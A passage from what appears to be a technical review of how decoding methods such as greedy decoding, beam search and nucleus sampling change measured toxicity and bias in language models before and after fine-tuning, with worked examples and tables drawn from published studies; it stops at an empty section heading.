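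How often does fine-tuning put a new token first? Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests under greedy decoding and looked up how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and within its top three at 92.2%. Other kinds of training give similar figures:

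- In *The Imitation Game* (2026), which trained models to reason, the more disruptive of two training methods kept the same top token at 78.9% of positions and chose one from outside the base model's top three at 5.5%.
- In *ADEPT* (2025), continued pretraining on mathematics chose a token from outside the top three at 4.37% of positions.
- *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked only at positions where reinforcement learning had changed the probabilities substantially. Even there, more than 80% of the new model's top tokens came from the base model's top three.

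These figures are only a rough guide, because none of the models was trained to be toxic. They suggest that most tokens that become the most probable were already ranked near the top. After a harmless prompt, a toxic word usually starts at a much lower rank, so its probability could rise a lot without greedy decoding ever choosing it.

Fine-tuning probably alters most greedy continuations somewhere, because a continuation has many positions where the top token could change. If the top token changed independently at 22.3% of positions, fewer than 1% of 20-token continuations would stay the same. Real positions are not independent, so the true share may differ. Lin and colleagues found the largest shifts in the first few tokens, where a change affects everything that follows.

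### Why the average still changes gradually

A test uses hundreds or thousands of prompts, and the gap between the most likely neutral token and the most likely toxic one differs from prompt to prompt. As training narrows these gaps, the prompts cross the threshold at different times.

Suppose that every prompt has one neutral and one toxic candidate, that the logit gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that training narrows every gap by the same amount $\delta$. The share of prompts for which greedy decoding picks the toxic token is then

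$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta - 3}{1.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For plain sampling, the toxic rate is the average of the toxic tokens' probabilities.

| Narrowing of the gaps | Greedy | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.85 | 8% | 17% |
| 1.7 | 19% | 28% |
| 2.55 | 38% | 42% |

In the five-token example, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between A and X by 1.7, which had no effect under greedy decoding. Averaged over these prompts, the same narrowing raises toxicity by 17 to 19 points under both methods. When the gap narrows by 2.55, toxicity rises by 36 points under greedy decoding and 32 under the other method, although greedy decoding's output is still less toxic.

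Averages in real experiments behave similarly. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* found a significant rise in toxicity under greedy decoding, averaged over 2,000 prompts, in its experiment with toxic Reddit documents. Scholten and colleagues found that, for two unlearning methods, the average score of sampled answers over a whole set of questions matched the greedy score, although individual answers varied considerably. Greedy decoding can therefore be a reasonable guide to the average over many prompts even when it is a poor guide to a single prompt.

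### Beam search favours stock phrases

Now add a second token to the example. X is the start of a stock phrase, and one particular token follows it with probability 0.9. After each neutral token, the most probable successor has a probability of 0.3. To keep things simple, fine-tuning leaves these second-step probabilities unchanged. With a beam width of 2, the search goes as follows:

| | Openings kept | Best phrase from each | Output |
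|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A (0.50), B (0.30) | 0.150, 0.090 | Neutral |
| After | A (0.40), X (0.22) | 0.120, 0.198 | Toxic |

Before fine-tuning, beam search drops X after the first step. Its phrase would have lost anyway, with a probability of only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. After fine-tuning, beam search keeps X after the first step and then picks its phrase, which has a probability of 0.198 against 0.120 for the runner-up, much as it picked "very warm" in the weather example. Beam search therefore writes the toxic phrase every time, while plain sampling writes it about 20% of the time. Greedy decoding still starts with A.

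Beam search also has a threshold, which comes earlier in the example than the one for greedy decoding. If the probabilities move steadily from their old values to their new ones, beam search outputs the toxic phrase once the shift is 93% complete. With a beam width of 3, it does so at 57%, because the wider beam keeps X as a candidate earlier in the shift.

Beam search favours predictable wording, toxic or not. Suppose that training continues until the toxic token X has probability 0.39 and the neutral token A has 0.30, but that A now starts the stock phrase and X has no successor above 0.3. Greedy decoding writes X. Beam search chooses the neutral phrase, which has probability 0.27, because any continuation through X has at most 0.117. One would therefore expect beam search to favour slogans, catchphrases and fixed insults over abuse that people word in many different ways.

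Holtzman and colleagues showed how strong the preference is by using GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of text from several sources. Text the model generated with beam search had a perplexity of 1.48, which corresponds to an average probability of about 68% per token. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, or about 8% per token. Greedy decoding was close to beam search, at 1.50, and nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ was close to human text, at 13.13.

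Aboulalaâ uses the term "likelihood trap" for the underlying problem that the most probable text is systematically untypical of the text a model usually generates. For example, if every position offers one neutral token with probability 0.7 and one toxic token with probability 0.3, regardless of the earlier tokens, the most probable 20-token text contains no toxic tokens. But plain sampling would produce such a text less than once in a thousand attempts, and its texts would contain six toxic tokens on average.

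Making the beam wider does not solve this. Holtzman and colleagues found that the two largest GPT-2 models tended to stop immediately after the prompt at beam widths of 64 or more. An empty continuation contains nothing toxic, so a very wide beam could make a model look safe without changing what it has learned.

### One toxic word makes the next more likely

Once a continuation contains an insult, the context for every later token resembles training passages that contain insults, and more insults tend to follow.

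Experiments with prompts support this. Gehman and colleagues found much higher scores for toxic prompts, but those prompts also differ from others in subject. *CMD* (2023) tested the toxic words more directly by replacing toxic segments of the context with a mask, which made the continuations less toxic. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's Gopher models, continuations became more toxic as the prompts did. This effect grew with model size and levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters.

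Sampling can enter a toxic context by chance. In the example, it draws X 22% of the time and then very probably completes the phrase, while greedy decoding never chooses X. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process in models after unlearning. Sampling sometimes picks an early token that greedy decoding always passes over, and the model then assigns high probability to the rest of the sensitive text.

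Greedy decoding and beam search enter a toxic context only if a toxic token or phrase scores highest, but they may then be less likely than sampling to leave it. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles the same sentence twice. More than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability on the second occurrence than on the first, and further repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off. The effect was strongest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind that greedy decoding and beam search produce. Sampling produces less probable sentences, and a single unlikely token can break a loop.

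A repetition loop can make a continuation more or less toxic. If greedy decoding reaches an insult early, it may repeat it to the end of the continuation, but if it gets stuck on a harmless sentence, no insult can appear. Greedy decoding therefore probably gives more continuations that are either entirely harmless or full of abuse than sampling does, and fewer with a single toxic word.

### Why no fixed ranking follows

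The ranking of the methods changes with the amount of training. The next table shows the results for half, all and twice the shift in the five-token example. For beam search, it shows whether the two-token output is toxic, calculated with the original second-step probabilities.

| Decoding method | Before | Half the shift | Full shift | Twice the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
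| Beam search, width 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain sampling | 8% | 19% | 30% | 52% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1% | 7% | 21% | 61% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0% | 14% | 24% | 57% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% | 57% |

Plain sampling gives the most toxic output at half the shift, although toxicity rises most with nucleus sampling. At twice the shift, plain sampling gives the least toxic output and the smallest rise.

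The prompt matters just as much. If the probabilities are the same as before fine-tuning but the two most probable tokens are the toxic ones, as might happen after a hostile prompt, plain sampling picks a toxic token 80% of the time, nucleus sampling 87%, sampling at temperature 0.5 about 95%, and both top-k with $k = 2$ and greedy decoding 100%. Cutting off the less probable tokens now removes neutral words. With greedy decoding, further toxic training would have no visible effect at this position, because the output is already always toxic.

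In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 Large's toxic tokens are mostly improbable after ordinary story prompts but among the most probable after toxic prompts. A stricter cut-off should therefore make the model's stories less toxic and its replies to toxic prompts more toxic.

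## Which decoding methods give more toxic text from the same model?

Which decoding method gives the most toxic text depends on the prompt. After ordinary story prompts, GPT-2 writes more toxic text when sampling can pick improbable tokens. After very toxic prompts, methods that keep to the most probable tokens give more toxic text, and beam search raises toxicity markedly. The gap between greedy decoding and sampling can also be very small. In a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it never exceeded 0.03 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

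### Story prompts and toxic prompts

Xu and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, varying the temperature, $k$, $p$ and the beam width while keeping each model fixed. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and Salesforce's CTRL, with 1.6 billion.

One set of prompts was 5,000 story ideas from the WritingPrompts dataset, such as "You are a god that hunts other gods", and the other was the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The models wrote up to 200 tokens per prompt, and Perspective scored the continuations without their prompts. For each setting, the researchers averaged the 5,000 scores to get mean toxicity, so sampling's score was not raised by having several chances to produce a toxic text.

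On story prompts, toxicity rose with larger $k$ and higher temperature. Raising $p$ increased toxicity only from about $p$ = 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL. On toxic prompts, by contrast, a smaller $k$ or $p$ or a lower temperature gave more toxic text. Every decoding method gave more toxic text on toxic prompts than on story prompts.

Beam search increased toxicity most clearly on toxic prompts. Xu and colleagues write that it "significantly improves the toxicity in generation, especially with a larger beam size", where "improves" means "increases". They attribute this to beam search choosing probable tokens even more often and reinforcing that choice at every step, and they later name high toxicity as a drawback of beam search in creative writing.

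Xu and colleagues show most of these results as curves. For GPT-2 Large with top-k sampling they also give exact scores, along with a measure of diversity that averages the share of distinct words and the share of distinct word pairs:

| $k$ | Toxicity, story prompts | Diversity, story prompts | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Diversity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.54 | 0.492 | 0.62 |
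| 20 | 0.206 | 0.62 | 0.480 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.209 | 0.68 | 0.470 | 0.73 |

On toxic prompts, toxicity falls as $k$ grows, as the curves suggest it should. On story prompts, it does not rise between $k = 10$ and $k = 40$, so the rise the researchers describe must occur outside this range. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, each average has a sampling error of about 0.003. The fall of 0.022 on toxic prompts would then be too large to be chance, while the differences on story prompts would be close to what chance could produce.

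The prompts affected toxicity far more than $k$ did. Switching from story prompts to toxic ones raised the average by at least 0.26, while increasing $k$ from 10 to 40 changed it by at most about 0.02.

For creative writing, Xu and colleagues recommend $p$ between 0.8 and 0.9 or $k$ between 20 and 40, because these settings avoid both repetition and the rise in toxicity. That advice suits a system whose users write harmless prompts. If many prompts are hostile, a stricter cut-off could make the output worse.

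### Are the toxic tokens really in the tail?

Xu and colleagues suggest that both patterns arise because toxic tokens rank low in probability after story prompts and high after toxic ones. They think that after a story prompt, most toxic tokens fall in the last 10% of the probability mass for GPT-2 Large and the last 20% for CTRL. They inferred this from the toxicity of the output, without checking the tokens' ranks.

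Their table shows that the tail cannot account for all of the toxicity. With $k = 10$, GPT-2 Large can choose only among the ten most probable tokens at each step, yet its stories still had an average toxicity score of 0.216. Part of that score arises because Perspective scores even harmless text above zero, but the rest has to come from fairly probable tokens. The tail may still explain why toxicity rises when the settings allow more tokens.

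Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in a study of social bias, *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*. They gave GPT-2 Small and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo sentence openings from Wikipedia and prompts that mention a group of people, such as "The gay person was known for". They generated 100 continuations per prompt at each decoding setting, cut each to one sentence, and counted how many of the words appeared on a list of 4,783 negative words.

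The share of negative words rose with $p$ in both models and on both sets of prompts. For one of the models, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 took the share from 0.34% to 1.67% after prompts about Christians, but only from 2.26% to 2.63% after prompts about atheists. The wider nucleus raised the share much more where negative words had been rare than where they were already common, as one would expect if the effect of truncation depends on how probable the unwanted words are to begin with.

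The same researchers also measured regard, a classifier's judgment of whether a text portrays a group positively or negatively. As $p$ increased, the share of GPT-Neo's continuations with negative regard rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists. In GPT-2, a higher temperature raised the share from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men.

All of these increases in $p$ stopped at 0.9, about where Xu and colleagues first saw toxicity rise in GPT-2 Large. The results probably differ because the teams measured different things. A sentence can disparage someone with ordinary words such as "ruthless" or "arrogant", which a model is likely to rank well above slurs and obscenities. Raising $p$ would then allow disparaging text before toxic text.

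Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, provide a further check. They generated 1,000 continuations per group from each of three models with 110 to 117 million parameters: GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2), GPT-2 Small and XLNet. For GPT-2 Small, the shares with negative regard were as follows:

| Group in the prompt | Top-k | Nucleus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
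| Straight | 18% | 31% | 13 points |
| Woman | 21% | 30% | 9 points |
| White | 24% | 36% | 12 points |
| Man | 31% | 36% | 5 points |
| Black | 35% | 46% | 11 points |
| Gay | 53% | 53% | 0 points |

Across the three models and six groups, nucleus sampling gave more negative text than top-k sampling in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two exceptions were both for prompts about gay people. The methods tied in GPT-2, while in XLNet 50% of continuations were negative under top-k sampling and 43% under nucleus sampling. In both cases, about half of the continuations were already negative under top-k sampling. This resembles the reversal that Xu and colleagues found on toxic prompts, but it is weaker and occurs after prompts without toxic words.

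However, the table does not isolate the effect of the cut-off. Sheng and colleagues ran top-k sampling with $k = 40$ at a temperature of 0.7, and nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ at the usual temperature of 1. The lower temperature alone would have made improbable words rarer.

Dhamala and colleagues avoided this problem by trying many values of each setting. They found that, with enough tuning, top-p, top-k and temperature sampling could all reach roughly the same combination of quality, diversity and bias. Negative regard and negative sentiment rose as the text became more diverse, with correlations above 0.83 on the short templates and above 0.90 on the Wikipedia openings. For these models, how much of the distribution a setting lets the model sample from seems to matter more than the choice of sampling method.

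Unusual text could also confuse the classifiers. Holtzman and colleagues observed that sampling without a cut-off gave the hardest text to understand, including an invented bird species called "umidauda". If classifiers tend to rate nonsense as toxic, settings that allow more unlikely words would appear to produce more toxic text than they do.

Dhamala and colleagues tested whether the regard classifier rates scrambled text as more negative by swapping words at random in 1,489 well-written sentences. The share classified as negative fell from 23.9% to 21.7% when they swapped half of the words. On 164 continuations that people had rated as poor, the classifier's verdicts correlated at 0.72 with human labels. Classifier error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the regard results. Perspective could behave differently, and swapping words at random is different from generating improbable ones.

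### Do models amplify the toxicity of their training text?

Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that language models write more toxic text than their training data would suggest under all common decoding methods. They cite average toxicity scores of about 0.21 for GPT-2 Large's stories with top-k sampling and 0.133 for 5,000 passages from WebText.

One possible explanation for the gap is that GPT-2 makes rare tokens somewhat more likely than they are in WebText. The average probability GPT-2 gives each token had a correlation of 0.96 with the token's frequency in WebText, but GPT-2's distribution was flatter. If toxic tokens are rare, sampling would therefore produce them more often than they occur in the corpus.

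This explanation does not fit the top-k results. With $k = 10$, sampling never reaches the tail, so a flatter tail cannot make the text more toxic, yet the average was still 0.08 above WebText's. The correlation is also weak evidence about insults, because very common words dominate it and averaging over all contexts hides how probable an insult is after any particular prompt.

A difference in genre could produce the gap without any amplification. WebText includes news and technical articles, while the prompts are for fiction, in which characters fight, threaten and swear. A fairer baseline would be the stories people wrote in response to the same prompts, which WritingPrompts also contains.

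Removing the prompt would also make the comparison fair. If a model had learned its corpus perfectly, plain sampling without a prompt would reproduce the corpus's toxicity, and any excess would come from the model. Figures from Gehman and colleagues come fairly close to this test and show no excess. About 1.6% of GPT-2 Small's unprompted texts were toxic, against an estimated 4.3% of WebText documents. But the unprompted texts came from nucleus sampling rather than plain sampling, and they were only 20 tokens long, which leaves less room for an insult than a whole document does. Neither comparison settles whether models amplify toxicity.

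Greedy decoding and beam search can amplify toxicity after a toxic prompt because they choose the most probable tokens more often than sampling from the model's probabilities would.

### Greedy decoding and beam search write blander text

Sheng and colleagues also compared greedy decoding and beam search with the two sampling methods. They used 2,019 prompts in African American English and 2,019 counterparts in a dialect closer to white speakers' usage. Each method wrote one continuation per prompt, which puts single-output and random methods on an equal footing. A program that adds up the emotional weight of words then labelled the texts. GPT-2 Small gave these results on the prompts in African American English:

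| Decoding method | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 16 | 14% | 67% | 18% |
| Greedy | 15% | 63% | 22% |
| Top-k, $k = 40$, temperature 0.7 | 17% | 57% | 26% |
| Nucleus, $p = 0.95$ | 20% | 49% | 31% |

Nucleus sampling gave the largest amounts of both negative and positive text. Among the continuations that were not neutral, between 39% and 44% were negative under every method. The methods differed mainly in how much emotion of either kind the text contained. The counterpart prompts gave a similar pattern, with the negative share ranging from 12% for beam search to 17% for both sampling methods.

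Greedy decoding and beam search also produced shorter and more uniform text. In a related test with 730 prompts, GPT-2's output contained 845 different words with beam search, 880 with greedy decoding and 3,443 with nucleus sampling. XLNet's beam search output contained only 217 different words and averaged 8.1 words per text, including the prompt. One of its complete outputs was "The Black person was known for their."

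Sheng and colleagues found that beam search had the lowest bias on several measures, but they warn that this could be because its output was less diverse. Likewise, a low toxicity score for beam search on harmless prompts could mean that the model wrote very little, or wrote much the same thing each time.

Beam search tends to give similar outputs for different prompts, as Aboulalaâ points out. This also makes the average toxicity score less reliable than you would expect from the number of prompts. If a thousand prompts produce variations on a few dozen sentences, one toxic phrase among those sentences can shift the average.

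These results are consistent with the high toxicity that Xu and colleagues found for beam search, because they found it most clearly with toxic prompts, after which the stock phrases that beam search favours are more likely to be abusive. A sample output from Sheng and colleagues hints at this even without an insult in the prompt. When a line of boastful slang ended with "im the king of this", GPT's greedy continuation was "world", while beam search put an obscenity before "world".

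### Greedy decoding and sampling in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

For chat models, the best available comparison is a short check by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *DecodingTrust*. They compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling at $p = 1$, which is plain sampling because it keeps every token. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 1,200 of the most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, using four instructions.

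| Instruction | GPT-3.5, greedy | GPT-3.5, sampling | GPT-4, greedy | GPT-4, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The two methods differ by at most 0.03 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 for GPT-4. Greedy decoding has the higher score in six of the eight comparisons, the same direction Xu and colleagues found on toxic prompts. But with about 1,200 prompts, a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The instruction had a much larger effect, raising GPT-4's score under greedy decoding from 0.17 to 0.88.

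The sampled scores are very unlikely to be best-of-25 figures, which would normally be well above the score of a single greedy continuation. The close match therefore suggests that sampling and greedy decoding gave similar results on average over many toxic prompts, though not necessarily similar text for each prompt.

All but one of these gaps are 0.02 or less, similar to the 0.022 gap between $k = 10$ and $k = 40$ on toxic prompts in GPT-2 Large. The two experiments may therefore agree better than their descriptions suggest, because the effect that Xu and colleagues emphasise on toxic prompts comes from beam search, which Boxin Wang and colleagues did not include in this check.

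The result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may not carry over to small base models. Both are large chat models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and avoid offensive language. Such training probably concentrates the probability on fewer tokens at each step, so sampling departs less often from the greedy choice. A base model continuing an open-ended story has many plausible next words to sample from.

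### Comparisons between groups can change direction

Decoding matters even more when a study compares a model's text about two groups. Dhamala and colleagues found that GPT-2 with top-p sampling portrayed Christians more favourably than Muslims on one side of a threshold near $p = 0.65$ and less favourably on the other. With top-k sampling, GPT-Neo switched between portraying Black people and white people more favourably at about $k = 250$.

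Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, also found that temperature can change which gender's text gets the higher toxicity score from Detoxify. In 10-token continuations by GPT-2, text about men scored higher at a temperature of 0.6, and text about women scored higher at a temperature of 1. At the default settings, the gap widened with length, with the score for women rising from 1.07 times that for men after 10 tokens to 1.43 times after 50.

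Greedy decoding gave disproportionately high toxicity ratios between the sexes. This may be partly because it produced one continuation per prompt, while sampling produced 20. Most toxicity scores are close to zero, so a few toxic texts can determine a group's average, and each one affects the average more when there are fewer texts.

In some cases the choice of toxicity classifier mattered more than the temperature. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-3 continue Wikipedia openings at two temperatures and two lengths, then compared the average toxicity for two groups. The ratio between the groups was 1.60 to 1.83 with Detoxify but 0.83 to 0.85 with Perspective, so at every setting the group that received the more toxic text depended on the classifier. A difference between two decoding methods is more convincing if it also appears with a second classifier.

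### Newer small models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the toxicity of a current small base model's continuations under all the main decoding methods, though recent work covers some related questions.

Decoding settings can also affect whether a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models always had a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7, while temperature made no discernible difference to the Mistral models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that the share of attacks that succeed against safety-trained reasoning models also tends to rise with temperature and, more mildly, with $p$ and $k$. If safety training has made a refusal the most probable reply, more random sampling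 will produce other replies more often. That would resemble the story prompts, where unwanted text is improbable and looser settings make it more likely. But a harmful answer can be polite, so these results do not show that toxicity rises in the same way.

Repetition also complicates comparisons with greedy decoding and beam search in newer small models. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports that GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a more recent family of small open models, produced significantly less fluent and more repetitive text with greedy decoding and beam search (width 5) than with sampling after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles.

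The quality of sampled text depends on the temperature. Allen G. (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 open models with 1 to 122 billion parameters on tasks that included coding, reasoning and long-form writing. At a temperature of 1, most sampling methods did about equally well. At a temperature of 2, nucleus sampling kept a median of 26% of its score at a temperature of 1, while a method that keeps the pool of candidate tokens small and steady kept all of its score. These scores measure task quality, not toxicity, but they matter for toxicity tests at high temperatures, where a model may be producing text that nobody would use.

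## Does the decoding method change the size of the fine-tuning effect?

The decoding method may change the size of the fine-tuning effect, but no published study appears to measure this for toxic text. Such a study would fine-tune the same model on toxic and on clean text, then test both copies with greedy decoding, sampling and beam search. The closest results show small gaps between methods. After fine-tuning on a partly toxic corpus, GPT-2 Small wrote toxic text about 14.5% of the time with both nucleus sampling and beam search. In larger models trained to work certain words into poems, the words appeared in 38.4% of greedy outputs and 38.9% of sampled ones. Neither experiment shows whether toxic fine-tuning has the same effect under every method.

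### The quantity to measure

Statisticians call the quantity an interaction. For two decoding methods $a$ and $b$, it is the fine-tuning effect under one minus the effect under the other:

$$I_{a,b} = \Delta_a - \Delta_b$$

If it is positive, fine-tuning raises toxicity by more under method $a$. Writing out the four averages and rearranging them gives

$$\text{Tox}(\theta_{\text{after}}, a) - \text{Tox}(\theta_{\text{after}}, b) = I_{a,b} + \big[\text{Tox}(\theta_{\text{before}}, a) - \text{Tox}(\theta_{\text{before}}, b)\big]$$

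The gap in toxicity between two decoding methods after fine-tuning equals the interaction (the difference between their fine-tuning effects) only if both methods gave equally toxic text beforehand. The effects can also differ when the final scores are equal. For example, if toxicity rises from 8% to 14% under sampling and from 5% to 14% under beam search, the effect is 3 percentage points larger under beam search.

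The answer can also depend on whether one subtracts or divides. In this made-up case, the two calculations disagree:

| | Before | After | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 3 |
| Greedy | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6 |

Fine-tuning adds more toxic outputs under sampling but increases them by a larger factor under greedy decoding. Someone who runs a service cares mainly about the number added, which is 80 per thousand outputs under sampling and 50 under greedy decoding. Logistic regression, a common way to analyse yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds ratios, which are close to ratios of rates when the rates are low, so it would show a larger effect for greedy decoding. A study should therefore report the toxicity rates before and after fine-tuning for each decoding method, along with any test result.

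### Nucleus sampling and beam search after the same fine-tuning

Taori and Hashimoto came closest to this comparison in a study of what happens when a model's output ends up in the training data of its successors. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small for one pass on 20,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, 23% of them toxic. The model then completed new prompts with up to 20 tokens, by either nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ or beam search with a width of 10. They used Detoxify to score one continuation for each of 14,442 test prompts, so sampling had no more chances than beam search to produce a toxic text.

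In each of 13 further rounds, the researchers added 5,000 sentences to the training set, 1,000 written entirely by people and 4,000 completed by the latest model. They then reset GPT-2 to its original weights and fine-tuned it on the enlarged set. By the last round, the set held 85,000 sentences, 52,000 of which a model had completed. The researchers ran everything with three random seeds.

| | Nucleus, first model | Nucleus, after 13 rounds | Beam, first model | Beam, after 13 rounds |
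|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per output | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

They counted quotation marks because the repetitive outputs often contained many of them.

The first models are the most useful for comparing decoding methods because they had the same training. Their toxic fractions were about equal, and with more than 14,000 prompts the standard error of each is only about 0.3 points. The fractions may have been similar because two tendencies cancelled out. Xu and colleagues found that beam search raised toxicity most clearly after toxic prompts, and RealToxicityPrompts contains both toxic and harmless ones.

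The equal scores do not show whether the decoding method changes the effect of fine-tuning, because the paper has no toxicity figures for GPT-2 before fine-tuning and no copy trained on clean text. If the original model had written toxic text 8% of the time with nucleus sampling and 5% with beam search, fine-tuning would have added 6.5 points with nucleus sampling and 9.5 with beam search. Surana and colleagues measured 4.2% for the same model before fine-tuning, but that figure cannot serve as the baseline because they used only non-toxic prompts, a different classifier and only nucleus sampling.

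The later rounds do not isolate the effect of decoding either. From the second model on, each version was trained on text that its own decoding method had produced, so the two versions had different weights. The 3-point fall is therefore an effect of retraining on beam-search output. In one published sample, the first beam-search model answered an angry prompt, written in capital letters, with little more than a row of quotation marks. Such quotation marks may also have contributed to the fall, since they leave less room for toxic words.

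*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* reports a similar experiment in which GPT-2 learned only from model-written endings. After nine rounds, its perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 29 to 83 with greedy decoding, to 78 with beam search, and to between 45 and 59 with four kinds of sampling. Here too the decoding method strongly affected what later models learned, but the researchers did not measure toxicity.

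### The calibration argument

Taori and Hashimoto expect sampling to stay closer to the training data than beam search, because sampling keeps the proportions a model has learned, while beam search can raise or lower them. They call a training procedure consistently calibrated if its models' outputs differ from the training data by no more than a small error $\delta$ on the quantity of interest.

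This implies that a single round of fine-tuning should move the toxicity of a model's continuations towards that of the corpus under sampling, but not necessarily under beam search. The fine-tuning effect can therefore differ between the two methods, but we can't predict from this which will show the larger effect.

The argument also limits how far toxicity can drift over many rounds. Suppose each round adds $m$ human-written examples and $k$ model-written ones. The drift away from the original human data is then at most

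$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta_0$$

where $\delta_0$ is the error of the first model. To see why, suppose that the drift has settled and the training data differ from human text by $b$. The model's outputs differ by at most $b + \delta_0$. A new batch mixes $k$ parts of such output with $m$ parts of human text, so it differs by $\frac{k}{m+k}(b + \delta_0)$. Setting this equal to $b$ gives $b = \frac{k}{m}\delta_0$, and adding the model's own error gives the bound. The proof assumes that the error does not grow as the dataset does.

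In the toxicity experiment, $m$ was 1,000 and $k$ was 4,000, so the factor is 5. The first model's error was 8.5 points (23 minus 14.5) under both decoding methods, so its output was no closer to the training data's toxicity with nucleus sampling than with beam search. One pass of fine-tuning may not have been enough to teach GPT-2 the corpus's toxicity, and nucleus sampling at $p = 0.9$ also excludes the least probable tokens.

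The bound is too loose to test much here. In the long run it allows a drift of 42.5 points in either direction. The paper's more exact formula gives a factor of just under 2 after 13 rounds, which allows any toxic fraction from about 6% to 40%. Both methods ended well inside that range. The increase in quotation marks under beam search is stronger evidence for the argument, because it exceeded the bound. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to beam search having no calibration guarantee.

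### Beam search after much heavier training

Earlier work had found that image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly give each answer about as often as it appears in those data, even though they always choose the most probable answer. To test whether this also happens with text, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 Small for five passes instead of one, at ten times the learning rate.

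The training loss fell from 3.5 to 0.4, so perplexity on the training text fell from about 33 to 1.5, while perplexity on unseen text rose from 32 to 599. The model had largely memorised its training set, yet its beam-search output behaved more like nucleus sampling's. That output's toxicity was more stable across the feedback rounds, and the last model wrote 0.8 quotation marks per output instead of 5.7.

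Some of this came from copying. A quarter of the 5-grams (runs of five words or tokens) in its output also appeared in the training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for nucleus sampling.

A model with a perplexity of 599 has little practical use, but training a small model for many passes on a few thousand toxic comments could easily produce one. Beam search would then probably return pieces of those comments, even if its output had changed little after a single pass. The interaction may therefore depend on the amount of training as well as on which two decoding methods are compared.

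### A toxic model's influence at different cut-offs

One table in *Leashing the Inner Demons* does contain scores before and after a change at several decoding settings. Xu and colleagues used the GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on toxic text to steer the original. At each step, the original model selected its $k$ most probable tokens, and the toxic model's preferences then decided among them. The scores are mean toxicity over 5,000 prompts of each kind:

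| $k$ | Story prompts, original | Story prompts, steered | Rise | Toxic prompts, original | Toxic prompts, steered | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.240 | 0.024 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 0.206 | 0.257 | 0.051 | 0.480 | 0.588 | 0.108 |
| 40 | 0.209 | 0.277 | 0.068 | 0.470 | 0.596 | 0.126 |

Going from $k = 10$ to $k = 40$ increased the toxic model's effect by about 0.04 on both sets of prompts. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, a difference calculated from four average scores has a standard error of about 0.006, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect also grew in relative terms, with steering multiplying story toxicity by 1.11 at $k = 10$ and by 1.33 at $k = 40$. On toxic prompts, a larger $k$ made the original model's text less toxic and the steered text more toxic.

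However, much of this interaction follows from the method. The candidates always came from the original model, so a larger $k$ gave the toxic model's scores more tokens to act on, and at $k = 1$ they could not have had any effect. When a fine-tuned model generates text without steering, the candidates are its own most probable tokens at any $k$. Steering also made the text more repetitive, especially at small $k$. On toxic prompts with $k = 10$, the diversity score fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The table shows that a decoding setting can change the measured effect of a toxic model, but the setting could have a quite different influence under ordinary fine-tuning.

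### Greedy decoding and sampling after training on planted words

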